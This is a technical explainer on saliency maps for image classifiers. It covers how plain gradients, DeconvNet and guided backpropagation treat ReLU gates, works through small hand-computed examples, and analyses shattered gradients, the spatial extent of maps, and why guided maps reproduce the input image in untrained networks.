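# Gradient shattering, guided backpropagation and the spatial extent of saliency maps

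## Saliency maps, ReLU gates and three ways to send a signal backward

A saliency map marks the pixels that a neural network's output depends on. It has the same height and width as the input image, and its values are large where a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot and zero where it would not change the output. People who build image classifiers use these maps to check whether a network responds to the dog in a photograph or to the lawn behind it. Medical researchers use them to see which part of a scan or heart trace a predicted diagnosis is based on. There are dozens of methods for producing saliency maps, and their results often conflict. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

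Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, produces maps that look unusually clean because it discards negative signals on the way back from the output to the pixels. Critics often say that it suffers from "shattered gradients" and shows too large a region. These two faults have different causes, and separating them requires some technical background.

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe each layer as a sequence of steps. The layer slides a set of learned filters over the image, or over the output of the layer below, and computes a weighted sum z at each position. It then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero. Some layers then apply max-pooling,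 which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Their network had eight layers. It took in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, applied 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer, and ended in a softmax, which converts the raw scores for the classes into probabilities.

The class score is the network's raw output for a class, before the softmax. Saliency maps usually explain this score rather than the probability, because a class's probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall.

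### The plain gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where importance is easy to read off. Suppose the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b. The size of each weight then gives the importance of its pixel. The score of a deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image I₀ it behaves like one, with weights

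w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

These derivatives, one per pixel, make up the plain gradient map. For a colour image, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman kept each pixel's largest magnitude across the three colour channels. They trusted the result because a small change to a pixel with a large derivative affects the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

They did not rely heavily on that expectation. When they used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a contest on a large collection of labelled photographs, they feared that the plain gradient map might cover too little of an object, picking out only its most distinctive part. So they took the top 5% of pixels in each map as a seed and used a segmentation program to extend it outward by colour. The method had a 46.4% error rate on the test set, against 29.9% for the winner, though it had learned from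 image labels alone, without marked object positions.

A single backward pass computes the derivatives, starting with the value 1 at the class score and applying the chain rule layer by layer down to the pixels. At a convolution, the signal goes back through the same filter weights in reverse. At a ReLU, the derivative is 1 if the input z was positive in the forward pass and 0 otherwise, so the signal either passes unchanged or stops. This 0-or-1 factor is called the forward gate. As long as no gate flips and the maximum in each max-pooling neighbourhood stays at the same position, the score is a linear function of the pixels and the gradient is exact, but the gradient jumps when a gate flips.

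### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus instead wanted to see what pattern in an image had caused a particular unit inside the network to respond, so they built a second network, the DeconvNet, that runs the first one in reverse. It sets every activation in the unit's layer to zero except the unit's own. It then undoes the pooling with "switches", which record the position of the maximum in each neighbourhood. Next, it applies a ReLU to the backward signal and filters the result with the first network's weights, flipped. The ReLU is there because activations in the forward network are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either.

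Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet, though not meant as a derivative, matches the gradient at convolutions and max-pooling and differs only at the ReLU. There, the gradient keeps a backward signal only if the forward input was positive. DeconvNet replaces this forward gate with a sign filter, which sets negative backward signals to zero.

Guided backpropagation applies both the forward gates and the sign filter. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network of twelve convolutional layers with no max-pooling, so it had no switches to record. DeconvNet produced no sharp or recognisable structure for the network's higher layers. They argued that units high in a network respond to many variants of a pattern, so no single image excites such a unit most, and a reconstruction has to draw on the actual input image. The pattern of open and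 closed forward gates supplies that information. They also kept the sign filter, reasoning that negative signals belong to neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, put the three rules in one notation. Write z for the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, R for the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass, and 1(·) for a factor that is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The signal T that continues downward is

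- plain gradient: T = R · 1(z > 0)
- DeconvNet: T = R · 1(R > 0)
- guided backpropagation: T = R · 1(z > 0) · 1(R > 0)

With an arriving signal of 2 or −2, the rules give these results:

| Forward input z | Arriving signal R | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| positive | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| negative | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

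Guided backpropagation passes a signal in only one of the four cases, but its maps are not necessarily the sparsest. Signals add up as they travel down, and removing a negative term from a sum can leave a larger total.

Guided backpropagation maps can still contain negative values, which matters when people take magnitudes. The method removes negative signals only at ReLUs, and no ReLU sits below the first layer of filters. A positive signal that leaves the lowest ReLU can therefore be multiplied by a negative filter weight on its way to a pixel.

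To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in their trained network with 2 by 2 max-pooling, which gave DeconvNet its switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again looked cleaner. They judged the results by eye on a few images and did not test whether the marked pixels were the ones the unit depended on. They also pointed out that neither method computes a true gradient, only an "imputed" version of one.

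Later accounts describe the motive somewhat differently. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) gives noise suppression as the key aim of both methods. It attributes the noise in plain gradient maps to the forward gate, which passes every signal at an active unit, informative or not, and blocks every signal at an inactive one. Sharper pictures were a selling point in 2014, but the reasons first given for the sign filter did not concern noise. They were that activations are positive and that the filter removes opposing neurons.

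### A network small enough to work by hand

Take an image with three pixels: o on the object, b in the background, and p on some detail that counts against the class. Let the class score be

y = 3·ReLU(o) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(b) − 2·ReLU(p),

with four separate hidden units, two of which read the same background pixel. Set o = b = p = 1, so that y = 1 and all four forward gates are open.

The backward pass sends the output weights 3, 1, −1 and −2 to the four units. Under the plain gradient all four pass, so pixel o receives 3, pixel b receives 1 − 1 = 0, and pixel p receives −2. The map is therefore (3, 0, −2). Changing the inputs confirms the values for b and p, since raising b from 1 to 2 leaves y at 1 and raising p from 1 to 2 lowers y to −1.

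Under guided backpropagation, the sign filter sets the −1 and the −2 to zero. Pixel o still receives 3, pixel b now receives 1 + 0 = 1, and pixel p receives 0, so the map is (3, 1, 0).

Both errors occur because the filter removes a path. The background pixel b has no influence on the score because its two paths cancel, so removing one leaves a false signal. The pixel p has a strong influence, but the filter removes the only path that carries it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) had already pointed out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that methods that discard negative signals can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively, as happens with p. The false mark on b is less obvious, but it is the error relevant to excess breadth.

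DeconvNet also gives (3, 1, 0), because the open gates block nothing. Changing the background pixel to b = −1 closes its two gates. The plain gradient stays at (3, 0, −2), guided backpropagation gives (3, 0, 0), and DeconvNet still gives (3, 1, 0). The forward gate therefore prevents some false marks in guided backpropagation, but only at units that are switched off.

The false mark also depends on the wiring. Suppose one hidden unit reads b and sends its output upward along two connections with weights 1 and −1. The network still computes the same function, but the two signals now cancel before they reach the ReLU, so the filter has nothing to remove and the guided map is (3, 0, 0). Sarpong and Commey list conditions one might ask of an attribution method, including implementation invariance (networks that compute the same function should receive the same map) and sensitivity (an input that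 changes the prediction should receive a non-zero value). Guided backpropagation fails both in this example. The plain gradient always satisfies implementation invariance, because a derivative depends only on the function.

The sign filter can remove positive evidence as well as negative evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network in which two inputs switch off a hidden unit h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), and the output is y = 1 − h. When both inputs equal 0.25, increasing either one raises the output. The plain gradient is (1, 1), where each entry is the product of two negative derivatives. Guided backpropagation sets the signal of −1 at the hidden unit to zero, so its map is (0, 0) and omits both inputs, because their positive influence passes through a unit that lowers the output. When both inputs equal 1, the hidden unit is off and the plain gradient is also zero, although setting both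 inputs to 0 would take y from 1 to 0. This second failure, saturation, is a limit of gradients in general and is not caused by the sign filter.

### Measuring spatial extent

"Too large a region" needs a number behind it. Three measures are in use, all of them taken on the magnitudes in the map.

- The count of pixels above a threshold.
- The radius, around some centre, that holds a given share of the map's total.
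- The share of the total that falls outside a known object.

They can disagree even on three pixels. We can place pixels o, p and b of the hand-worked network in a row at positions 0, 1 and 2, with the object covering o and p. The magnitudes along the row are (3, 2, 0) for the plain gradient and (3, 0, 1) for guided backpropagation.

| Measure | Plain gradient map | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
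| Pixels above half the map's maximum | 2 | 1 |
| Radius around o that holds 90% of the total | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the total outside the object | 0% | 25% |

Guided backpropagation shows the smaller region by the count, but the larger one by the radius and by the share outside the object. If p did not belong to the object, the share outside would be 40% for the plain gradient and 25% for guided backpropagation, which would reverse the ranking by that share. Calling one method's maps "broader" means little without stating the measure and, preferably, the reason for choosing it.

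Each of these measures has a limitation. A threshold set at a quantile of the map's own values, like the 95% quantile of Simonyan and colleagues, selects 5% of the pixels in every map (ties aside), so it locates the strongest pixels but doesn't measure how far the map spreads. The radius makes sense only where there is a natural centre, as there is for a single unit that receives input from a fixed patch of the image. The share outside an object depends on how much of the image the object fills. For example, a uniform map has 75% of its total outside an object that fills a quarter of the image. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, mention a variant that corrects for this, the ratio of the mean value outside a bounding box to the mean value inside it. A uniform map scores 1 whatever the size of the box.

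*Deep Learning for Classifying and Cognitive Profiling of Subcortical Vascular Cognitive Impairment*, a brain-imaging study from May 2026, computed a guided map for each patient, ran a statistical test across patients at every point of the brain, and kept the points with a corrected P value below 0.05. The size of this thresholded region reflects how consistently the patients' maps agree. Including more patients could enlarge it without any individual map becoming broader.

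### Variation across inputs and variation across pixels

The word "shattered" also leads people to confuse variation across inputs with variation across pixels. Let g(x) be the gradient at image x. Variation across inputs is the difference between g(x) and g(x + δ), where δ is a slight change to the whole image. The mathematical result on shattering is about this kind of variation, and shows that a ReLU network's gradients at different inputs become less correlated as the network gets deeper. The speckle in a saliency map is variation across pixels, which is the difference between neighbouring entries of the same g(x).

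Either can occur without the other. Take a linear score whose weights are random numbers. Its gradient map looks like television static, so variation across pixels is as high as it could be, yet the map is identical for every image and variation across inputs is zero. For the opposite case, let s be the sum of all the pixels and let

y = ReLU(s) − 3·ReLU(s − 1).

Every pixel has the same derivative, so the map is flat. But when s goes from 0.99 to 1.01, a change nobody would notice in the image, the derivative at every pixel jumps from 1 to −2.

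Guided backpropagation gives 1 at every pixel on both sides of that jump, because the sign filter removes the −3. The filter can therefore hide an abrupt change in the gradient, so guided backpropagation doesn't necessarily suffer more from shattering than the plain gradient does. But the filter doesn't hide every such change. If the −3 were +3, both maps would jump from 1 to 4.

The literature often conflates the two senses. Munroe and colleagues attribute noisy gradient maps to "shattered gradients", which they describe as similar pixel values having very different derivatives. That could mean two neighbouring pixels of similar brightness in one image, or one pixel at two slightly different brightnesses. Only the second reading is close to the mathematical result. The two kinds of variation may well be linked in trained networks, but that needs an argument, since the examples above show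 that no such link holds for networks in general.

The word "noise" also needs care because the speckle in gradient maps may faithfully describe what the network does. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced a method of averaging gradients, lists this as one of several possible explanations. If a network does depend on scattered pixels, a cleaner map would be less accurate.

### The claim and its two parts

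This matters because guided backpropagation is still in use. In *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, published in September 2026, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues trained a network to locate an abnormal electrical pathway in the heart from a twelve-lead electrocardiogram. They used 8,842 synthetic recordings from a virtual model of one person's heart. The version of the network they chose to explain placed the pathway in the correct one of 24 regions 94.12% of the time. They explained its decisions with guided backpropagation, with Grad-CAM (a coarser map built from the last convolutional layer), and with the product of the two. Other 2026 work uses the method similarly, including *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes*, which applies it to brain scans of people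 with Parkinson's disease.

The heart study's ranking of leads also depends on spatial extent. Ragonesi and colleagues ranked the twelve leads by each lead's share of the combined map's total magnitude, and lead V2 ranked first. The calculation is the same as for the share falling inside or outside an object. The shares change if the sign filter marks stretches of the signal that have no influence, or hides stretches that have a negative influence. The study multiplied by Grad-CAM because guided backpropagation does not inherently focus on any one class, but this cannot restore what the filter removed. Shrikumar and colleagues raised this objection to the combined method in 2017. In favour of the ranking, an earlier simulation study also found the largest changes in lead V2, and a cardiologist reviewed the maps.

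The complaint about breadth has a clear source in *SonoNet*, a 2017 system that finds standard views of a fetus in live ultrasound. Its first saliency maps, made with guided backpropagation, highlighted the fetal anatomy but also tended to highlight the background, which harmed automatic localisation. Two other works report what looks like the opposite. In *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the sign filter reduced the number of pixels with high importance on a 34-layer network. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports many more zero-valued pixels in guided maps than in the gradient, and explains that a pixel stands out only if some path joins it to the output through active units with positive derivatives all the way.

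These findings are compatible because the two that favour guided backpropagation are based on pixel counts, while the ultrasound complaint is about where the marked pixels lie. A map can have fewer marked pixels and still have more of them in the wrong place, as the three-pixel table shows. The account by paths gives only a necessary condition. It can rule pixels out, but it does not show that a pixel with a qualifying path has any net influence. The background pixel b in the hand-worked network, for example, has such a path.

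*Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation* (2022) comes closest to stating the complaint about noise directly. It says that greater depth may make gradients noisier and more discontinuous, which it calls the shattered gradient problem, and that methods which accumulate only positive gradients are more susceptible to this noise. Its examples are Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, not guided backpropagation. The description is doubtful even for Grad-CAM, because in the formula that Ragonesi and colleagues give, the method averages gradients of both signs and removes negative values only at the end. Nie and colleagues found guided maps much cleaner than plain gradient maps on a trained network, even though dropping negative terms could plausibly make noise worse by preventing errors of opposite sign from cancelling. The guided maps were also almost the same whichever class they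 chose, which they attribute to the method partly recovering the input image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the maps hardly change even when random weights replace the trained ones, so a map can evidently be clean without being faithful to the network.

So the claim that guided backpropagation suffers from shattered gradients and shows too large a region is really two claims, one about noise and one about breadth. Noise means scattered values that come from the gradient itself, so a plain gradient map should show it at least as clearly. Breadth means marks on pixels that the output does not depend on. These marks remain because the sign filter removes the signals that would have cancelled them, so a plain gradient map of the same network should not contain them.

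Either fault can occur without the other. In the hand-worked network, the plain gradient is (3, 0, −2) for every image whose three pixels are positive, so it doesn't shatter there, yet guided backpropagation marks the background pixel in all of those images. A linear model with random weights has no ReLU for the sign filter to act on, so all three rules give the same map. That map is pure speckle, but it isn't too broad, because every marked pixel affects the score.

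## Shattered gradients: a network with one input and one output

The term "shattered gradients" comes from research on training very deep networks, not from research on saliency maps. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) tried to explain why residual networks train so well. A residual network has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. By 2017, researchers had largely stopped gradients from vanishing or exploding with depth by carefully choosing the size of the initial random weights and using batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to mean zero and variance one over a batch of examples. But very deep networks without skip connections trained badly even with these methods. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed that the gradients in these networks have a reasonable size but have lost their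 structure.

### Brown noise and white noise

Gradients in a real network are hard to visualize because they have a huge number of dimensions and depend on the loss and the batch of data. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore built a network that takes one number and outputs one number, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. Its gradient at any input is a single number, the slope df/dx. They plotted this slope at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. A network without ReLUs would give a horizontal line.

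With one hidden layer, the plot looks like brown noise, which is the running total of many independent random steps. The reason is visible in the formula. Write the network as

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · ReLU(x − bᵢ).

Unit i is active when x is above its threshold bᵢ, so the slope at x is the sum of the weights wᵢ of all active units. As x increases, each threshold it passes adds one random weight to the sum, so the slope follows a random walk. Neighbouring slopes are similar because they share most of their terms. If 100 units are active at one point and 110 at another, the two slopes have 100 terms in common and a correlation of √(100/110), or about 0.95. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that, as the number of units grows, the slope converges to Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, when position is measured by the share of units that are active.

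At 24 layers, the plot looks like white noise, in which every value is independent of the others. Neighbouring points on the grid are less than 0.016 apart, yet the slope at one gives almost no information about the slope at the next. Balduzzi and colleagues also computed the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between slopes a fixed distance apart, and averaged it over 20 random networks. As they added layers, it quickly approached the autocorrelation of white noise. The slopes of a 50-layer residual network fell between those of a shallow network and white noise, and kept some visible structure.

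This harms training because the methods that adjust the weights rely on similar examples needing similar adjustments. If a unit's effect on the output changes sign from one example to the next, the adjustments largely cancel when averaged over a batch.

### Counting paths

Balduzzi and colleagues explain the move towards white noise with a theorem about paths. A path picks one unit in each layer on the way from the input to the output, and its weight is the product of the connection weights along it. By the chain rule, a path contributes to the gradient only if every forward gate on it is open. The gradient at input x is therefore

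g(x) = Σ W(path) · A(path, x),

where W is the weight of the path, and A is 1 if all its gates are open at x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are L layers of N units, and the connection weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks. Two different paths are then uncorrelated. They differ in at least one connection, and the mean of the product of their weights contains the mean of that connection's weight, which is zero. So in the average of g(x)·g(y) over the random weights, the only terms left are those in which a path is multiplied by itself. Each of these contributes the product of L variances, (2/N)ᴸ, which gives

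average of g(x)·g(y) = (number of paths open at both x and y) × (2/N)ᴸ.

The next step is to count the open paths. Balduzzi and colleagues call two inputs "typical" if half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, as would happen if coin flips set the gates.

- **Variance.** At one input, N/2 units per layer are open, which makes (N/2)ᴸ open paths. The variance of the gradient is (N/2)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1, whatever the depth.
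- **Covariance.** At two inputs, N/4 units per layer are open for both, which makes (N/4)ᴸ shared paths. The covariance is (N/4)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ.

The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so it is also 1/2ᴸ. With ten layers it is 1/1024, or about 0.001. In each layer, half of the units open at x are also open at y, so across ten layers only one in 1,024 of the paths open at x is also open at y.

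### What skip connections change

In a residual network, a path can go through a layer's units or skip the layer. The skip connection has no gate, so it is open at every input. Without batch normalisation, each layer multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance by 1 + ½ = 3/2. The correlation after L layers is then (3/4)ᴸ, which is about 0.056 for ten layers, nearly 60 times the value without skip connections. It still falls exponentially, and reaches 0.001 at 24 layers. Scaling every layer down by √2 stops the variance from growing but leaves the correlation unchanged.

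Batch normalisation slows the decay much more. The signal on the skip connections builds up from layer to layer, and batch normalisation scales it back down before each layer's units process it. The contribution of each new layer is therefore an ever smaller part of the total. The variance grows in proportion to L and the covariance only in proportion to √L, so the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. Designers can slow it further by multiplying each layer's contribution by a constant β, often between 0.1 and 0.3. For large depths the correlation then falls as 1/(β√L). The products in the proof give these values:

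| Network | Correlation at L = 10 | Correlation at L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | 0.056 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Balduzzi and colleagues checked the pattern on convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, using batches of 256 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. They measured how close the gradients at different images came to pure noise by their relative effective rank, which is low when the gradients resemble one another. This rank rose much faster with depth in the networks without skip connections.

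They also tested whether shattering is what makes deep networks hard to train. They set the initial weights so that the ReLUs cancel out and the network starts as a linear function, whose gradient cannot shatter. With this initialization, networks of about 200 layers trained without skip connections and performed about as well as a residual network. An ordinary ReLU network of 198 layers did worse than a linear model, which reached 40% accuracy.

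### Limits of the theorem

Balduzzi and colleagues say that their analysis applies to networks at initialisation and that shattering should decrease during training, but people make saliency maps to explain trained networks. The proof also treats the pattern of open gates as fixed while it averages over the weights, although the weights determine which gates open. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the rates of decay, but not the exact numbers, to stay the same if the set-up changes.

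The theorem also does not account for the distance between inputs. It applies to typical pairs, and two almost identical images are not a typical pair. If the share of units active for both inputs is c instead of a quarter, then by the same counting each layer multiplies the correlation by 2c. If two images are so similar that c is 0.49, the factor is 0.98, and the correlation after ten layers is still about 0.82. If no gate flips between the images, their gradients are identical. So the theorem alone does not establish that gradients at nearby inputs are unrelated. The evidence for that comes from the plots of the one-input network.

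*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports a related effect in two trained networks of 121 and 152 layers. Averaging over very slightly altered copies of an image worked less well than averaging over more strongly altered ones. The paper's explanation is that most of the slightly altered copies stay in a region where the gradient is constant.

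Balduzzi and colleagues measured how often a unit is active for both of two inputs, and found the assumed quarter only in networks with batch normalisation. Without it, the share rises with depth, and by layer 50 a unit tends to be active either for every input or for none. A unit that is always active behaves linearly, so it does not contribute to shattering. In a deep network without batch normalisation, such as the original VGG-16 (a 16-layer image classifier that appears in many saliency papers), the correlation at initialisation should therefore fall more slowly than 1/2ᴸ.

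### From two images to two pixels

The theorem is about variation across inputs, so using it to explain speckle, which is variation across pixels, takes a further argument.

Shattering cannot cause speckle in a fully connected network, the kind the theorem covers. The derivative for a pixel is the sum over the open paths that start at that pixel. Paths from two different pixels start with different connections, so the two sums share no paths and the two derivatives are uncorrelated. This holds at every depth. The gradient map of an untrained, fully connected network is already noise with a single hidden layer, and adding layers cannot make the derivatives for neighbouring pixels any less correlated.

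Convolutional networks are different because they apply the same filters at every position. Suppose moving the whole image one pixel to the right leaves the class score unchanged. Ignoring the edges of the image, this holds for a network that moves its filters one pixel at a time and averages over all positions at the end. The gradient map then moves with the image, so the derivative at pixel 8 of the moved image equals the derivative at pixel 7 of the original. Comparing pixels 7 and 8 within one map is therefore the same as comparing pixel 8 at two inputs, the image and its moved copy. If the gradients at those two inputs are uncorrelated, so are the neighbouring values in the map.

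Shattering could thus produce speckle in a convolutional network, but only if moving the image by one pixel flips many gates. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are usually similar, so the share of gates open for both may be well above a quarter. Most real networks also have strides, pooling or fully connected layers, which break the exact equality. The size of the effect in a trained network has to be measured.

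### How the term entered writing on saliency maps

Researchers discussed noisy gradients in 2017 without calling them shattered. *SmoothGrad* conjectured that the noise comes from sharp local fluctuations in the derivative. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found high-frequency noise in the maps of Inception V3, a large image classifier. They linked it to the attribution methods' poor accuracy in predicting whether a pixel raises or lowers the score.

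*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the phrase "derivative noise" and shows that the gradient can jump suddenly even in a shallow network. A two-layer ReLU network can compute the larger of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂). Its gradient is (1, 0) when x₁ is larger and (0, 1) when x₂ is larger, so a tiny change near x₁ = x₂ can move all the importance from one input to the other. In 2019, *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* still listed discontinuous gradients as one of three hypotheses for the noise.

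The hypothesis became a standard explanation in the following years. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) name shattered gradients as one of the main difficulties in explaining deep networks. As evidence, they fed VGG-16 consecutive frames from a video of an athlete lifting a barbell and tracked the score for "barbell" and its gradient. The gradient changed much faster than the score, and they conclude that an explanation based on the gradient would also be noisy.

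This is useful because the theorem does not cover trained networks such as VGG-16. But it covers only one video and one class, and it compares inputs, not the pixels of one map. Some of the change is also expected, because a faithful map has to move with the barbell. The derivative at a fixed pixel should therefore change even if the score stays the same.

The same review contains figures that count mildly against a link between shattering and speckle. Samek and colleagues saved their maps as JPEG images and used the file size to measure how much information a viewer has to take in. JPEG files get larger with fine detail, so their size also roughly measures variation across pixels. They did this for Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient between a reference image and the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. The average file was 5,795 bytes for VGG-16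 and 5,978 bytes for ResNet-50, a residual network with batch normalisation. If shattering were the main source of speckle, we would expect the residual network to produce smoother maps. The comparison is weak because the averaging removes some noise, the multiplication adds detail from the photograph, and the two networks differ in other ways.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) applies the explanation to guided backpropagation. Draelos and Carin list it with plain gradients, DeconvNet and other methods that work back to the pixels, and say that shattered gradients give all of these maps a "white noise" appearance, which in practice keeps them from being specific to a class. They cite Nie and colleagues, among others, in support. But Nie and colleagues found guided maps to be clean, and attributed their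 lack of class sensitivity to image recovery. Draelos and Carin also mention image recovery a few paragraphs later.

Two papers from 2022 also attribute noisy saliency maps to shattering. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* names saturation as another cause, but takes the opposite view of guided backpropagation, presenting it as a method that removes the noise. *NoiseGrad*, by Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, cites Samek and colleagues for the claim that shattering often makes gradient-based maps noisy.

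Papers in 2026 still use the term in different ways. Sarpong and Commey stay close to the theorem and describe gradients that become "approximately independent across inputs" as depth grows. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) attributes unstable results to shattering in Grad-CAM and related methods. The theorem applies less naturally there, because L counts the layers between a unit and the output, and Grad-CAM's gradient usually passes back through only a few. The theorem gives a correlation of 1/4 for two layers and 1/1024 for ten.

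### Adding the sign filter

The theorem concerns the plain gradient, and its proof does not carry over to guided backpropagation. Ancona and colleagues show that several methods can be written as the same sum over paths, with the derivative at each unit replaced by another function of the unit's forward input z. The forward gate is such a function, but the sign filter depends on the signal arriving from above. That signal is itself a sum over many paths, so the filter cannot be split into a factor for each path.

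We can still keep the other assumptions of the theorem and follow the signals down one layer at a time. Let r be the correlation between the backward signals at two typical inputs. In a wide, untrained network each signal is a sum of many random terms, so it is close to a normal distribution with mean zero. For the plain gradient, each layer of gates halves r. Guided backpropagation also replaces each signal with its positive part. Two positive parts have a positive average product even if the original signals were unrelated, because neither can be negative. The random weights of the next layer down bring the mean of each signal back to zero, but the correlation remains. Working out the averages for normally distributed signals gives

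r(next) = [√(1 − r²) + r · (π − arccos r)] / 2π.

Both methods start at the output with r = 1, since the same output weights apply to both inputs.

| Layers passed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Under guided backpropagation the correlation levels off at about 0.22 instead of falling to zero, so the sign filter makes shattering less severe in this model. Like the theorem, the calculation covers only untrained, fully connected networks and compares inputs rather than neighbouring pixels.

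The correlation that the filter preserves becomes a drawback when we compare two classes at one image. Both signals then pass through the same forward gates, which doubles the right-hand side of the formula. In an untrained network, the plain gradients of two classes start out uncorrelated and remain so. The correlation between the guided signals rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and about 0.87 after ten, and it approaches 1 as depth increases. In a deep enough network of this kind, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class.

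*When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports a similar effect in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. It treats the backward pass as a product of matrices, one per layer, and proves that a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns every starting signal into the same pattern at a different size, so the choice of class hardly affects the result. Measurements on both networks showed this convergence for guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and every other modified backward rule tested except DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues. The negative signals that the sign filter discards are crucial for avoiding this convergence.

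## Guided backpropagation in a network with random weights

In a deep untrained network, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class. Nie and colleagues worked out that in a convolutional network this map is approximately the input image.

Their main proof covers a network of three layers: the image, one layer of filters with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores. Each of the N filters has p weights and looks at one small patch of the image at a time. Write wᵢ for the weights of filter i and yⱼ for the pixel values in patch j. The score of a class is

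S = Σ vᵢⱼ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ),

where the sum runs over all filters and patches, and vᵢⱼ is the upper weight that connects filter i at patch j to the score. All the weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. The network has learned nothing, so an honest map of it should look like noise. The plain gradient map does, but the guided map looks like the photograph.

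### Why the photograph comes back

The backward signal that arrives at a hidden unit is simply the unit's upper weight. It goes through the forward gate and then back through the filter's weights to the pixels. For a single patch y, the map is therefore a sum over filters:

- plain gradient: Σ vᵢ · 1(wᵢ · y > 0) · wᵢ
- guided backpropagation: Σ max(0, vᵢ) · 1(wᵢ · y > 0) · wᵢ

The upper weights have mean zero, and about half of them are negative. The sign filter sets the negative ones to zero, which raises the mean to c/√(2π), or about 0.4c.

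The forward gate changes the average filter. Without it, the mean is also zero, because random filters point in all directions. The gate keeps only filters with wᵢ · y > 0, which lie on the same side as the patch. Their components perpendicular to y cancel on average, but their components along y are all positive, so they add up. The mean of the gated filters is 0.4c · y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch vector. This mean has the same pattern of light and dark as the patch.

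The upper weights and the filters are independent, so the mean of their product is the product of their means, about 0.16c² · y/‖y‖. Summing over N filters multiplies this mean by N, but the random deviations grow only as √N. With enough filters, each patch's sum is close to a scaled copy of the patch, and adding the overlapping patches at their original positions reassembles the image.

Under the plain gradient, the upper weights still have a mean of zero, so the mean of the product is zero whichever filters the gate selects. This leaves only random deviations of about the same size at every pixel. The image affects these deviations by determining which filters contribute, but they don't resemble the image. DeconvNet also fails. It makes the upper weights positive but has no forward gate, so the filters average to zero.

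This also explains why guided maps look clean. Neighbouring values in the map are similar because neighbouring pixels in the photograph are similar, so the gradient itself does not have to be smooth.

The sign filter matters here only because it gives the upper weights a positive mean, so a network whose upper weights are already positive behaves the same way without it. Adebayo and colleagues analysed such a network, which applies a single 3 by 3 filter, then a ReLU, and sums the results over all positions. Every upper weight is 1, so guided backpropagation and the plain gradient are identical. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine gates around it are open. The pattern of open gates is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the plain gradient map works as an edge detector.

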